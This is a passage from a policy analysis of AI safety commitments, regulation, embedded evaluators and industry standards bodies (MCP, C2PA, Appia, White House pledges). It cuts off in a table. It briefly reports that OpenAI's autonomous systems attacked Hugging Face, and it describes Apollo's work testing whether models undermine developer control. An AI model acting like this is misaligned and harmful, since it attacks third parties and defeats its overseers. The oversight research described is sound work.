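The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts give companies letter grades. CSIS reports that in the 2025 index only three of seven companies described substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Some of the institute's evidence comes from questionnaires. In its answers, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes as outside testers, and said it gave testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the versions it was about to launch (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

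The Midas Project's tracker uses a narrower measure, the companies' own Seoul commitments. It gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. SaferAI rates risk management at companies that have published frameworks.

These grades reward disclosure, since graders rely mostly on what companies publish or report about themselves. A secretive company with excellent safeguards could score lower than an open one with mediocre safeguards. That bias is tolerable if the purpose is to encourage openness, but a poor grade is therefore only weak evidence of dangerous conduct, and a good grade doesn't guarantee safety. The Midas grades are the most useful for judging a coalition, because they compare what signatories did with what they agreed to do. By that standard, much of the adoption after Seoul was symbolic or incomplete.

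### The European code and its holdouts

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, but it words these duties broadly. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains in detail how to meet them. Its chapter on safety and security closely resembles the companies' frameworks. For example, it requires signatories to define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who compared the code with several company frameworks and found that they had much in common.

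Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies, while a company that does not sign has to convince the European Commission in some other way and can expect more questions. The banking alliance offered its members no benefit of this kind, which depends on a regulator.

Most of the leading Western developers signed the code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Mistral was one of the six Seoul signatories that METR later listed as having no framework. By signing the code, it committed again to producing one.

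Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta's own framework contained all nine of METR's elements, so it was objecting to this text and to what signing would imply, not to having a framework. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which dealt with severe risks, and rejected the rest, including the rules on copyright. Dividing the code into chapters thus kept a reluctant company committed to the safety rules. The organiser of a safety coalition could likewise keep safety rules separate from more commercial disputes.

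Not signing became riskier on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories can also be fined for breaking the Act, but they have an agreed way to show that they comply.

The most contentious part of the code was the requirement for outside evaluation. The final text requires it unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the working group on technical measures, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". Industry representatives complained that requiring outside evaluation went beyond the Act.

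### California's law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill on advanced AI in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and would have put duties on companies that rent out computing power. A year later he signed a milder law, S.B. 53. A large developer must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it sets capability thresholds. It must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

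Under S.B. 53, a company that ignores its own framework breaks the law, whereas in 2024 it would have faced criticism. But the company still chooses the thresholds and safeguards, so the law also gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, which leaves it freer to revise its voluntary policy.

CSIS compared S.B. 53 with five other state bills, the European code, the Seoul commitments and a legislative proposal by Anthropic. All nine require developers to have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. They differ more in which developers and harms they cover. S.B. 53 applies to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By public estimates from May 2026, only three models had passed that computing threshold,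 all from xAI and OpenAI. The European threshold is a tenth as high and covered about fifteen more models. Europe also counts violations of fundamental rights as serious incidents, whereas the American bills concentrate on mass deaths and damage above $1 billion.

The bills that became law mostly required what leading companies already did. California legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bill, as did New York legislators after fierce opposition, but Illinois kept it. CSIS calls the measures with the widest support a "minimum common denominator". Voluntary frameworks seem to have helped lawmakers by showing that the requirements were practical, but they also made it easier for companies to oppose anything stricter. Anthropic's race to the top produced laws that hold slower companies to roughly the established practice, but it did much less to raise that practice. In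 *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in implementing S.B. 53 to matter well beyond the state, so the level of practice required could still change.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version, which no longer implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. The new text separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the filters against biological and chemical weapons it introduced in May 2025, but moved protection against theft by governments to the recommendations.

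Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available before such studies ended. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness, and no company could reach the highest level of security alone.

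Anthropic also argued that a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful ones and lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Askell and her co-authors described this dilemma in 2019, and a reader raised it as an objection on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. Anthropic added that the old policy had given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

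Williams and Freund point out that the old policy was already conditional, so the main change was in the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and would lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters because two companies that always match each other will stay as strict or as lax as they were at the start. In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic used to have a threshold of zero, meaning it would act without waiting for others, but it now waits for others before adopting the most expensive safeguards.

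Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now consider developers' safety commitments worthless and ask why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They thought a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted governments to act, whereas an admission of high risk in a report would attract much less attention. They also argued that if Anthropic believed only collective action would work, it should be campaigning harder for regulation, and that it could have made more promises of its own, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

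They came to view the change more favourably because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. The new version also increased openness by requiring Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally, and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable.

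The honesty argument is persuasive for safeguards that no company can yet build. It is weaker for the pause, because Anthropic could have kept a conditional promise, such as to pause if three named competitors also paused. Williams and Freund also worried that companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would copy the retreat and leave out the reports.

### Evaluators inside the companies

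Anthropic's risk reports still relied on the company's own account of itself. METR (2026) reviewed part of the first report in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. For example, the sample in a survey of how people used the models was too small, and the questions too coarse, to show much about the overall risk.

Outside testers had usually seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a developer may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it and because many risks depend on how the company monitors its models. Apollo, which tests models for deception, cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The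 problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders normally test.

In a September 2026 essay on pacing AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He compared them with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to do so unilaterally. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. It explains that Anthropic cannot publish some safety-relevant information because it would help criminals or competitors, but can let evaluators see that information and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but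 Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that it has no veto over the evaluators' conclusions.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An arrangement that existed only for show would probably not have produced this disagreement. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether the redactions affected METR's findings.

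Before the team arrived, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do the job. Some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also considered METR too small and noted that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that others distrust evaluators because of their links to the effective altruism movement.

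The point about authority is the most serious. INPO's inspectors could rely on an insurer and a federal regulator if a nuclear operator ignored them, but METR has only publicity. Anthropic also remains free to choose who examines it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

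OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November. Each has a limited task:

- Apollo has six people there for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them.
- METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
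- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The terms are more restrictive than Altman's pledge suggested. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Another condition, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information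 or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential. This right gives readers some protection, since they can at least learn what the evaluators could not examine. OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards for this kind of evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

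### Imitation, law or public alarm

Anthropic credits its safety framework with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. The timing is consistent with that claim, but also with other explanations. President Biden's order on AI and the first international AI safety summit, both in autumn 2023, came after Anthropic published its framework and before the other two companies published theirs. METR had also introduced the idea before any company used it. CSIS thinks that rules and company practices developed together because the same companies, academics and campaigners took part in the discussions everywhere.

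The dates of adoption help to separate these explanations. Adoptions should follow gradually after each new example if companies copy one another, but cluster around a deadline if they are responding to an outside demand, as trial registrations did in September 2005. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks that month. All twelve companies on METR's list signed the Seoul commitments, at the Seoul summit or later, whereas imitation alone would probably have brought in at least one company that hadn't signed. This isn't conclusive, because companies that already planned a framework had more reason to sign, but it suggests that a public promise with a deadline did more than Anthropic's example to increase the number of frameworks from three to twelve.

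The content of the frameworks also suggests why companies adopted them. A company that only needs to satisfy a demand will do the minimum, whereas one that competes to look careful will copy its rivals' stricter features or improve on them. On METR's evidence, both kinds exist. Six companies' frameworks have every element, while Cohere's lacks most of those that could delay a product.

The spread of embedded evaluators is harder to explain because everything happened within weeks. NPR links Altman's pledge to both Anthropic's announcement and the alarm over the Hugging Face attack. His wording, "employee-like access", is close enough to Amodei's to suggest imitation. But when the programme began, OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a White House accord that both companies had signed. Mowshowitz thinks it plausibly does, but that it falls short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI appears to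 have copied Anthropic's promise and then carried out only the weaker commitment it shared with the accord's other signatories.

A better test of imitation would be a developer that lets evaluators in without having signed the accord or had an embarrassing incident. If Anthropic ended METR's access and OpenAI followed while the accord was still in place, imitation would be the more likely explanation. If OpenAI kept its assessors, the accord or public pressure would be more likely.

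Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon provide another case. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) reports that they plan to set up their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Rivals have some reason to fear being left out. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) describes competitors' pushback against the largest developers' recent calls for regulation, and links to a post in which Cohere asks who gets to define the rules. If Cohere joined the body before any law required it to, it would probably do so more to influence the wording of the standards than out of admiration for the first three frameworks.

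## AI industry consortia for connecting tools, labelling content and checking conformity

AI companies that compete for customers already write technical standards together. The companies behind the leading chatbots took about a year to adopt the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside tools. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has hundreds of members and a standard for attaching signed records of origin to images and video, but many of these records never reach a viewer. The Appia Foundation opened in June 2026 to turn general AI standards into criteria that an assessor can check. A few willing companies started each of these efforts, and their results differ mostly because companies gain more from following some standards than others once other companies follow them too.

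### What MCP does

A model without tools can suggest sending an email, but a person has to send it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes users opening calendars and finding documents on the model's instructions. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 so that models could do these tasks directly.

Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), programmers generally had to write a separate connection for each pairing of an AI application with a tool. Under MCP, whoever runs a tool sets up a small program, called an MCP server, that describes in a common format what the tool can do. Any application that supports MCP can then use the tool. Connecting five AI applications to 1,000 tools therefore takes 1,005 pieces of software, one for each application and each tool, instead of 5,000.

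MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers by December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. Its main software kits were being downloaded more than 97 million times a month. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly. By that December, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, all competitors of Anthropic's Claude, also supported the protocol, which is better evidence of its success.

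### Why staying out became expensive

MCP has the strong network effects that safety standards usually lack. Each new server makes the protocol more useful to AI developers, and each new application gives tool owners another reason to build a server. Suppose 1,000 tools already support MCP. A sixth developer could reach all of them by writing one connection to MCP. If it insisted on its own format, it would have to write 1,000 connections itself or persuade 1,000 other organisations to do so. At $2,000 each, the connections would cost $2 million, and its customers would still have to wait.

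A developer that stays out also gains no advantage over rivals that adopt MCP, because adopting it doesn't delay their products as a long safety test would. Refusing it makes a company's own product less useful, so the fear of missing out is well founded and grows with every adopter.

Going first was cheap too, because Anthropic could use MCP to connect Claude to tools even if no competitor ever adopted it.

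The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is weak evidence that companies will accept expensive safety rules. It also lets a misbehaving model do more, since a model connected to an email account can send messages as well as draft them. But a standard that everyone needs could include safety requirements that few companies would adopt separately. If the protocol required applications to log every action a model took, a developer that refused might lose access to thousands of tools. The requirement would have to be light, because the protocol is open and companies that found the requirement too burdensome could agree on a version without it.

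### From Anthropic's project to a shared foundation

A company that builds its products on a competitor's protocol risks the competitor changing the protocol to suit its own interests. The UNIX makers split into two alliances over a similar suspicion. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after widely used open-source software.

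The payments company Block had approached the Linux Foundation earlier that year about a neutral home for goose, its software for building coding agents (AI systems that write and change programs on their own). The Linux Foundation told The Stack that Anthropic wanted the same for MCP, and that the two companies thought one foundation would be stronger than two. OpenAI soon joined them with AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents.

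Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, each paid $350,000 for top-level membership, which includes a seat on the governing board and a say over the budget and new projects. The second level costs $200,000 and lets a company nominate someone for a shared seat. Each project's maintainers still make its technical decisions, and the Linux Foundation holds the trademarks, so no member can take the protocol back.

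The first rivals adopted MCP before the move, so it cannot explain their decision. It may help to keep them, and it certainly attracted others. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) described an "avalanche of interest" after 97 companies joined at the first opportunity. Another 43 organisations joined in May (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026) and 57 in August, including Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026) puts the total at 247 in August and 305 in October.

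Anyone can use MCP without joining, so these members are mostly paying for influence and contacts. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) tells prospective members that they can "directly shape emerging standards". Influence matters because the protocol keeps changing. The July 2026 version changed how servers handle connections, and organisations that depend on MCP have to adapt to such changes whether or not they helped make them. The foundation's director says new members are asking how agents prove their identity and who is accountable for what agents do. The companies asking these safety questions include banks, which have a commercial reason to want answers.

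### How a C2PA record is made

Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three other organisations formed C2PA in 2021. Adobe already had a programme for recording how people made and edited images, and the BBC and Microsoft had one for news. C2PA combined the two approaches in a public specification for what it calls Content Credentials.

A camera that supports the standard writes a list of statements about a picture, such as which device took it and when. It also calculates a short code from the file's contents, which will no longer match if someone alters the picture. It then signs both with a secret key. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the statements, code and signature together a manifest. Editing software can add signed statements about later changes, and an AI image generator can add one saying that it made the picture. The viewer's software checks the signatures using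 digital certificates in the same format as those that identify websites.

Leica sold the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023. Adobe has built it into its design programs.

C2PA's records guarantee less than the coalition's name suggests. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) explains that checking software can detect tampering with the record and changes to some parts of the file, but the specification lets other parts change undetected. The paper accuses some of C2PA's advocates of overstating what the technology can do. A valid record also does not show that a picture is truthful. Someone could use a signing camera to photograph a fake on a screen, and the record would correctly state that a camera took the picture.

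### Where the record gets lost

Some files never get a record. In 2025, OpenAI's video generator Sora attached one to videos made in its app, but not to videos that software developers made through a separate service. Meta's image generator instead used a standard label from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). IPTC reports that Instagram recognised some of Meta's labelled images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

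Other files lose their record before they reach the viewer. A screenshot copies the picture but not the record. Saving the file in another format can also remove the record, and most social media sites remove it when someone uploads a picture. Platforms also sometimes use the data internally without displaying it, as Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main figures in C2PA, acknowledged to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception.

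A label reaches the viewer only if the generator attaches the record, the upload preserves it and the platform displays the label. If each step works 80 percent of the time, the viewer sees a label in only 51 percent of cases, even though each company can truthfully report a success rate of 80 percent.

As one remedy, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends adding an invisible watermark to the picture itself. Watermarks survive more kinds of processing and can point to a copy of the lost record. OpenAI has released a public tool that looks for both Content Credentials and SynthID, a watermark developed by Google. If it finds neither, it gives no verdict, since someone may have removed them. At launch, the tool covered only OpenAI's own images. When Indicator looked for public detectors from thirteen companies in August 2026, it found six and fooled five of them.

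### Who joined, and what the platforms did

OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee in May 2024, as it announced in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*, and C2PA announced in September that Amazon had joined too. By late 2025 Google, Meta and Microsoft were also on the committee, and the hundreds of other members included Sony, Nikon, Intel and the Associated Press. Twitter had been a member until Elon Musk bought it.

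In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried a record naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms as a test (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to see. Three companies on C2PA's steering committee owned platforms in the test.

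This was a single video, but Indicator published a much larger test the same month. Over three weeks, it shared 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest did best, labelling 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label pictures from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

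Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube recognised everything from OpenAI's tools, so platforms could evidently label everything when a generator marked its files in a way they could read. Meta still did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to its generator's output, despite its seat on the steering committee.

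Indicator and the Post measured different things, so Indicator's results do not show that the platforms had stopped removing records. A platform can label a video correctly and still remove its record. Viewers then see the label, but nobody can use the record to check where the video came from.

### Why hundreds of members were not enough

C2PA's members included camera makers, news agencies, software companies and platforms, but each controls only part of the route from camera to viewer. Adding fifty more camera makers would achieve little if the main platforms kept removing the records. The coalition needed particular members to act, as Heal and Kunreuther's model of airline security would suggest, but it could not make them do so once they had joined.

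Platforms also had less to gain than other members. Adobe and the camera makers can sell the feature to photographers who want to prove their work is genuine. A platform has to rebuild part of its upload system, and most of the benefit goes to viewers, who do not pay extra for it. Brendan Quinn of IPTC told Indicator that platforms had the talent to adopt the standard "tomorrow" but lacked the will. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, said there might be real technical obstacles and asked the companies to describe them.

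Browsers block websites that lack a valid certificate, but platforms cannot do the same with pictures that lack a record, because most genuine pictures have none. A set of 1,000 photographs might include 100 fakes, all without records. If 10 percent of the 900 genuine photographs have a record, 810 do not, and a photograph without one has an 11 percent chance of being fake, barely above the 10 percent chance for any photograph in the set. If 99 percent of the genuine photographs have a record, only nine do not, and the chance rises to 92 percent. Missing records become informative only when nearly everyone uses the standard, so early adopters get little of this benefit.

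In July 2026, TikTok moved from ordinary membership of C2PA to its steering committee. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that the company was also planning an in-app guide to recognising AI-generated content. The seat gives TikTok more influence over the specification, but Meta's example shows that a seat doesn't guarantee a platform will label AI-generated content. A third audit by Indicator would be better evidence of whether TikTok's practice had changed.

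Laws may do more than new consortium members to spread content labelling. A California law signed in October 2025 requires large platforms to make information about AI generation or editing "conspicuously available". Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, says European transparency rules forced Anthropic to start watermarking text from its models.

He also passes on a warning from the human rights group WITNESS about making such records hard to avoid. In its hypothetical, a documentary maker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it, and enters her name, email address and country when installing it. She later wants to send journalists footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. If the software puts her details in the record, the file could identify her even though she never used AI. Platforms often remove these records, which defeats the standard's purpose but may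 protect people like her. A stricter rule would need to let people remove personal details while keeping the statement that a picture came from AI.

### Appia's two layers

Under international standards, organisations should manage the risks of their AI systems, but customers still need a way to check that a particular system meets those standards. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June 2026 to write criteria for checking this. Its first thirteen members included three AI model developers, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other ten were the chip designer Arm, the payments company Mastercard, the equipment makers Siemens, Schneider Electric, Omron, Mitsubishi Electric and Ericsson, the compliance specialists Nemko and Naaia, and the insurer Armilla AI.

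Appia divides its specifications into two layers. The first, "Requirements and Guidance", sets out what an organisation has to do, drawing on existing standards such as those of ISO and IEC. The second, "Assessment Enablement", sets out how someone can check that it has done so. A general duty to manage risk throughout a system's life would belong in the first layer, and the tests and documents that count as proof in the second. Roberts and Ziosi had proposed a similar division of labour between formal bodies and consortia.

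The specifications are also modular, so each company has to demonstrate only what it controls. If a developer has shown that its model meets the relevant criteria, companies that build on the model can reuse that evidence. Suppose 500 employers use the same model to screen job applications. Checking the model costs $100,000, and checking how one employer has set it up costs $5,000. If every employer checks both, the total is $52.5 million. If the developer checks the model once and shares the results, the total falls to $2.6 million.

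Reuse could also put pressure on developers that never joined, because an employer would prefer a model that comes with evidence to one that leaves the employer with a $100,000 bill. Appia's members include large industrial buyers, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, that could demand evidence from their suppliers, as buyers did with ISO 9000. But if the developer's test missed a serious fault, all 500 employers would be relying on the same mistake. The evidence could also soon be out of date, because developers replace their models so often.

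Meeting the criteria will not prove that a company has obeyed the law. Nemko Digital (2026), part of a Norwegian testing group, describes conformity as a technical result whose legal value depends on the country and the law concerned. The Appia Foundation has left open whether it will run certification schemes itself. Until someone runs such a scheme, a company can endorse the criteria without anyone checking whether it meets them.

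### Early influence as a reason to join

Appia says that anyone will be able to use its specifications free of charge, so the main thing it can offer members is a part in writing them. Nemko's announcement calls early participation "the chance to shape the criteria" before they are settled, and says the work of the coming months will affect AI assessment for years. Appia's FAQ makes almost the same appeal.

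Companies that fear losing a say in the rules have a reason to join Appia early, and joining is an easy precaution even for those that doubt it will succeed. This incentive does not last, because Appia planned to publish detailed specifications in August 2026, only two months after the launch, according to Nemko. Companies that join later can still influence revisions, but to attract them the coalition will need customers who ask for evidence.

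Members want different things from the criteria. Nemko and Naaia sell services that help companies comply, so they benefit if many organisations need assessment. Armilla insures AI systems and wants information it can use to set prices. Dawson (2026) stresses in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems* that Armilla was the first insurer to join. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will have their own models assessed, so they have reason to prefer criteria they already meet. Assessors and insurers might resist very weak criteria, since nobody pays much for a certificate that everyone can get. But an assessor could still be content with criteria that take a lot of work to check and do little for safety.

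People affected by AI systems have no comparable role. Appia plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society, but its members write the text. Its executive director, Craig Shank, talks about AI decisions on loans, schools and jobs, but none of the thirteen organisations represented borrowers, parents or workers.

Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Amazon were absent at the launch, and none appears to have announced joining since. Their absence need not mean opposition, since Anthropic had helped to found the Agentic AI Foundation six months earlier and Amazon sits on C2PA's steering committee. They can also use the specifications without joining, but if they don't use them, customers comparing models will have reusable evidence for only some of the leading ones. An organiser could ask the industrial members to request that evidence from every supplier, which would give the four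 companies a stronger reason to take part than another invitation to help with drafting.

OpenAI's membership in Appia is informative mainly because the company was previously absent from formal standards work, as Roberts and Ziosi had noted. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists eight other bodies in which the company takes part, including the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, and says Appia will help national institutions trust one another's work. Joining one more body requires very little of a company of OpenAI's size, so a better measure of its commitment would be whether it submits its most capable model for assessment and publishes the result.

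### The standards proposal at the G7

On the day Appia opened, heads of AI companies had lunch with G7 leaders in Evian, France. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments not to "splinter" into incompatible rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI told them not to leave their responsibilities to companies like his.

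Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the idea if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. The Washington think tank, whose donors include Google and Meta, warned that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem of conflicting rules while letting governments appear to act. It also wanted standards of behaviour, covering outside developers' access to models and computing power, and audits of the companies' conduct.

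It turned to finance for two precedents. In both, an international body writes the standard and others penalise those who ignore it. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted, which damages their access to financial markets. National regulators enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold.

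MCP is voluntary, but a developer would struggle to sell an AI agent that ignored it, so Brookings goes too far in saying that a standard with voluntary compliance is "only a suggestion". That description fits C2PA much better, because platforms could join the coalition, help to write its specification and then discard the provenance records. Rules on access to computing power would probably fare no better without enforcement, because large companies would have to give up an advantage over competitors to comply.

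Enforcement also affects who will take part. The large Chinese companies Alibaba and Ant Group have joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which asks them to cooperate on tools they want to use anyway. They would have much less reason to accept a US-led body with the power to punish them, and Hassabis's plan to work with "the international democratic community" does not obviously include them. The G7 could still require foreign developers to meet the standard before selling in its markets, which would apply to a Chinese company with customers in Europe but not to one that sells only in China.

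## White House pledges by AI companies in 2023 and 2026

Leading AI companies have signed safety pledges at the White House twice, under President Biden in 2023 and President Trump in September 2026. Neither pledge carried penalties. Researchers checked what the 2023 signatories had published about their conduct and found evidence for a little over half of what the companies had promised. The second pledge is narrower but has since gained deadlines, the first on 31 December 2026.

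### The commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight voluntary commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The companies promised to have both their own staff and outside testers check their models for dangers, such as whether they could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They agreed to share information about risks with one another and with governments, guard their model weights against theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

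The two rounds of pledges in 2023 covered different models. The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company behind the leaders could sign it without ever building a model it covered. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best, which suited that round's signatories, most of which did not compete at the frontier.

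The Biden administration treated the commitments as a first step. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes them as measures companies could adopt immediately while the government moved "urgently on regulatory action". The signatories intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

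### What the companies could show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the eight commitments. A company earned a point if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it was doing what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 363 (about 76 percent), and settled the rest with their co-authors.

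The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3 percent, or four points out of 30.

Companies scored highest on pledges that also served their commercial interests. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Half the companies also scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is surprising because these rewards only work if companies publicise them.

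Some of the scores are probably too low. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may guard its model weights well but keep the details secret from potential thieves. Other scores are generous. A company with no audio or image models automatically earned all four points for marking AI-generated content. Every company earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. Meta earned its child-protection point by partnering with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

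The study also has no baseline. Suppose one company met 20 of the 30 indicators before signing and meets 21 now, while another went from 3 to 11. The first scores 70 percent and the second 37, but the pledge may have changed the second company far more. Wang and her co-authors acknowledge that nobody can tell from public information what the signatories would have done without the commitments. They recommend that future pledges define success, fit the kind of company that signs, and require each signatory to report on its progress, for example after six months.

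### Whether late joiners complied less

The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that followed in September averaged 44.6. This is what the theory of bandwagons would predict if the later companies signed because others had and then did little. But membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading developers, separates the companies even more sharply than the date of signing:

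| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed July 2023, in the Forum by the end of 2024 | 6 | 74.4% |
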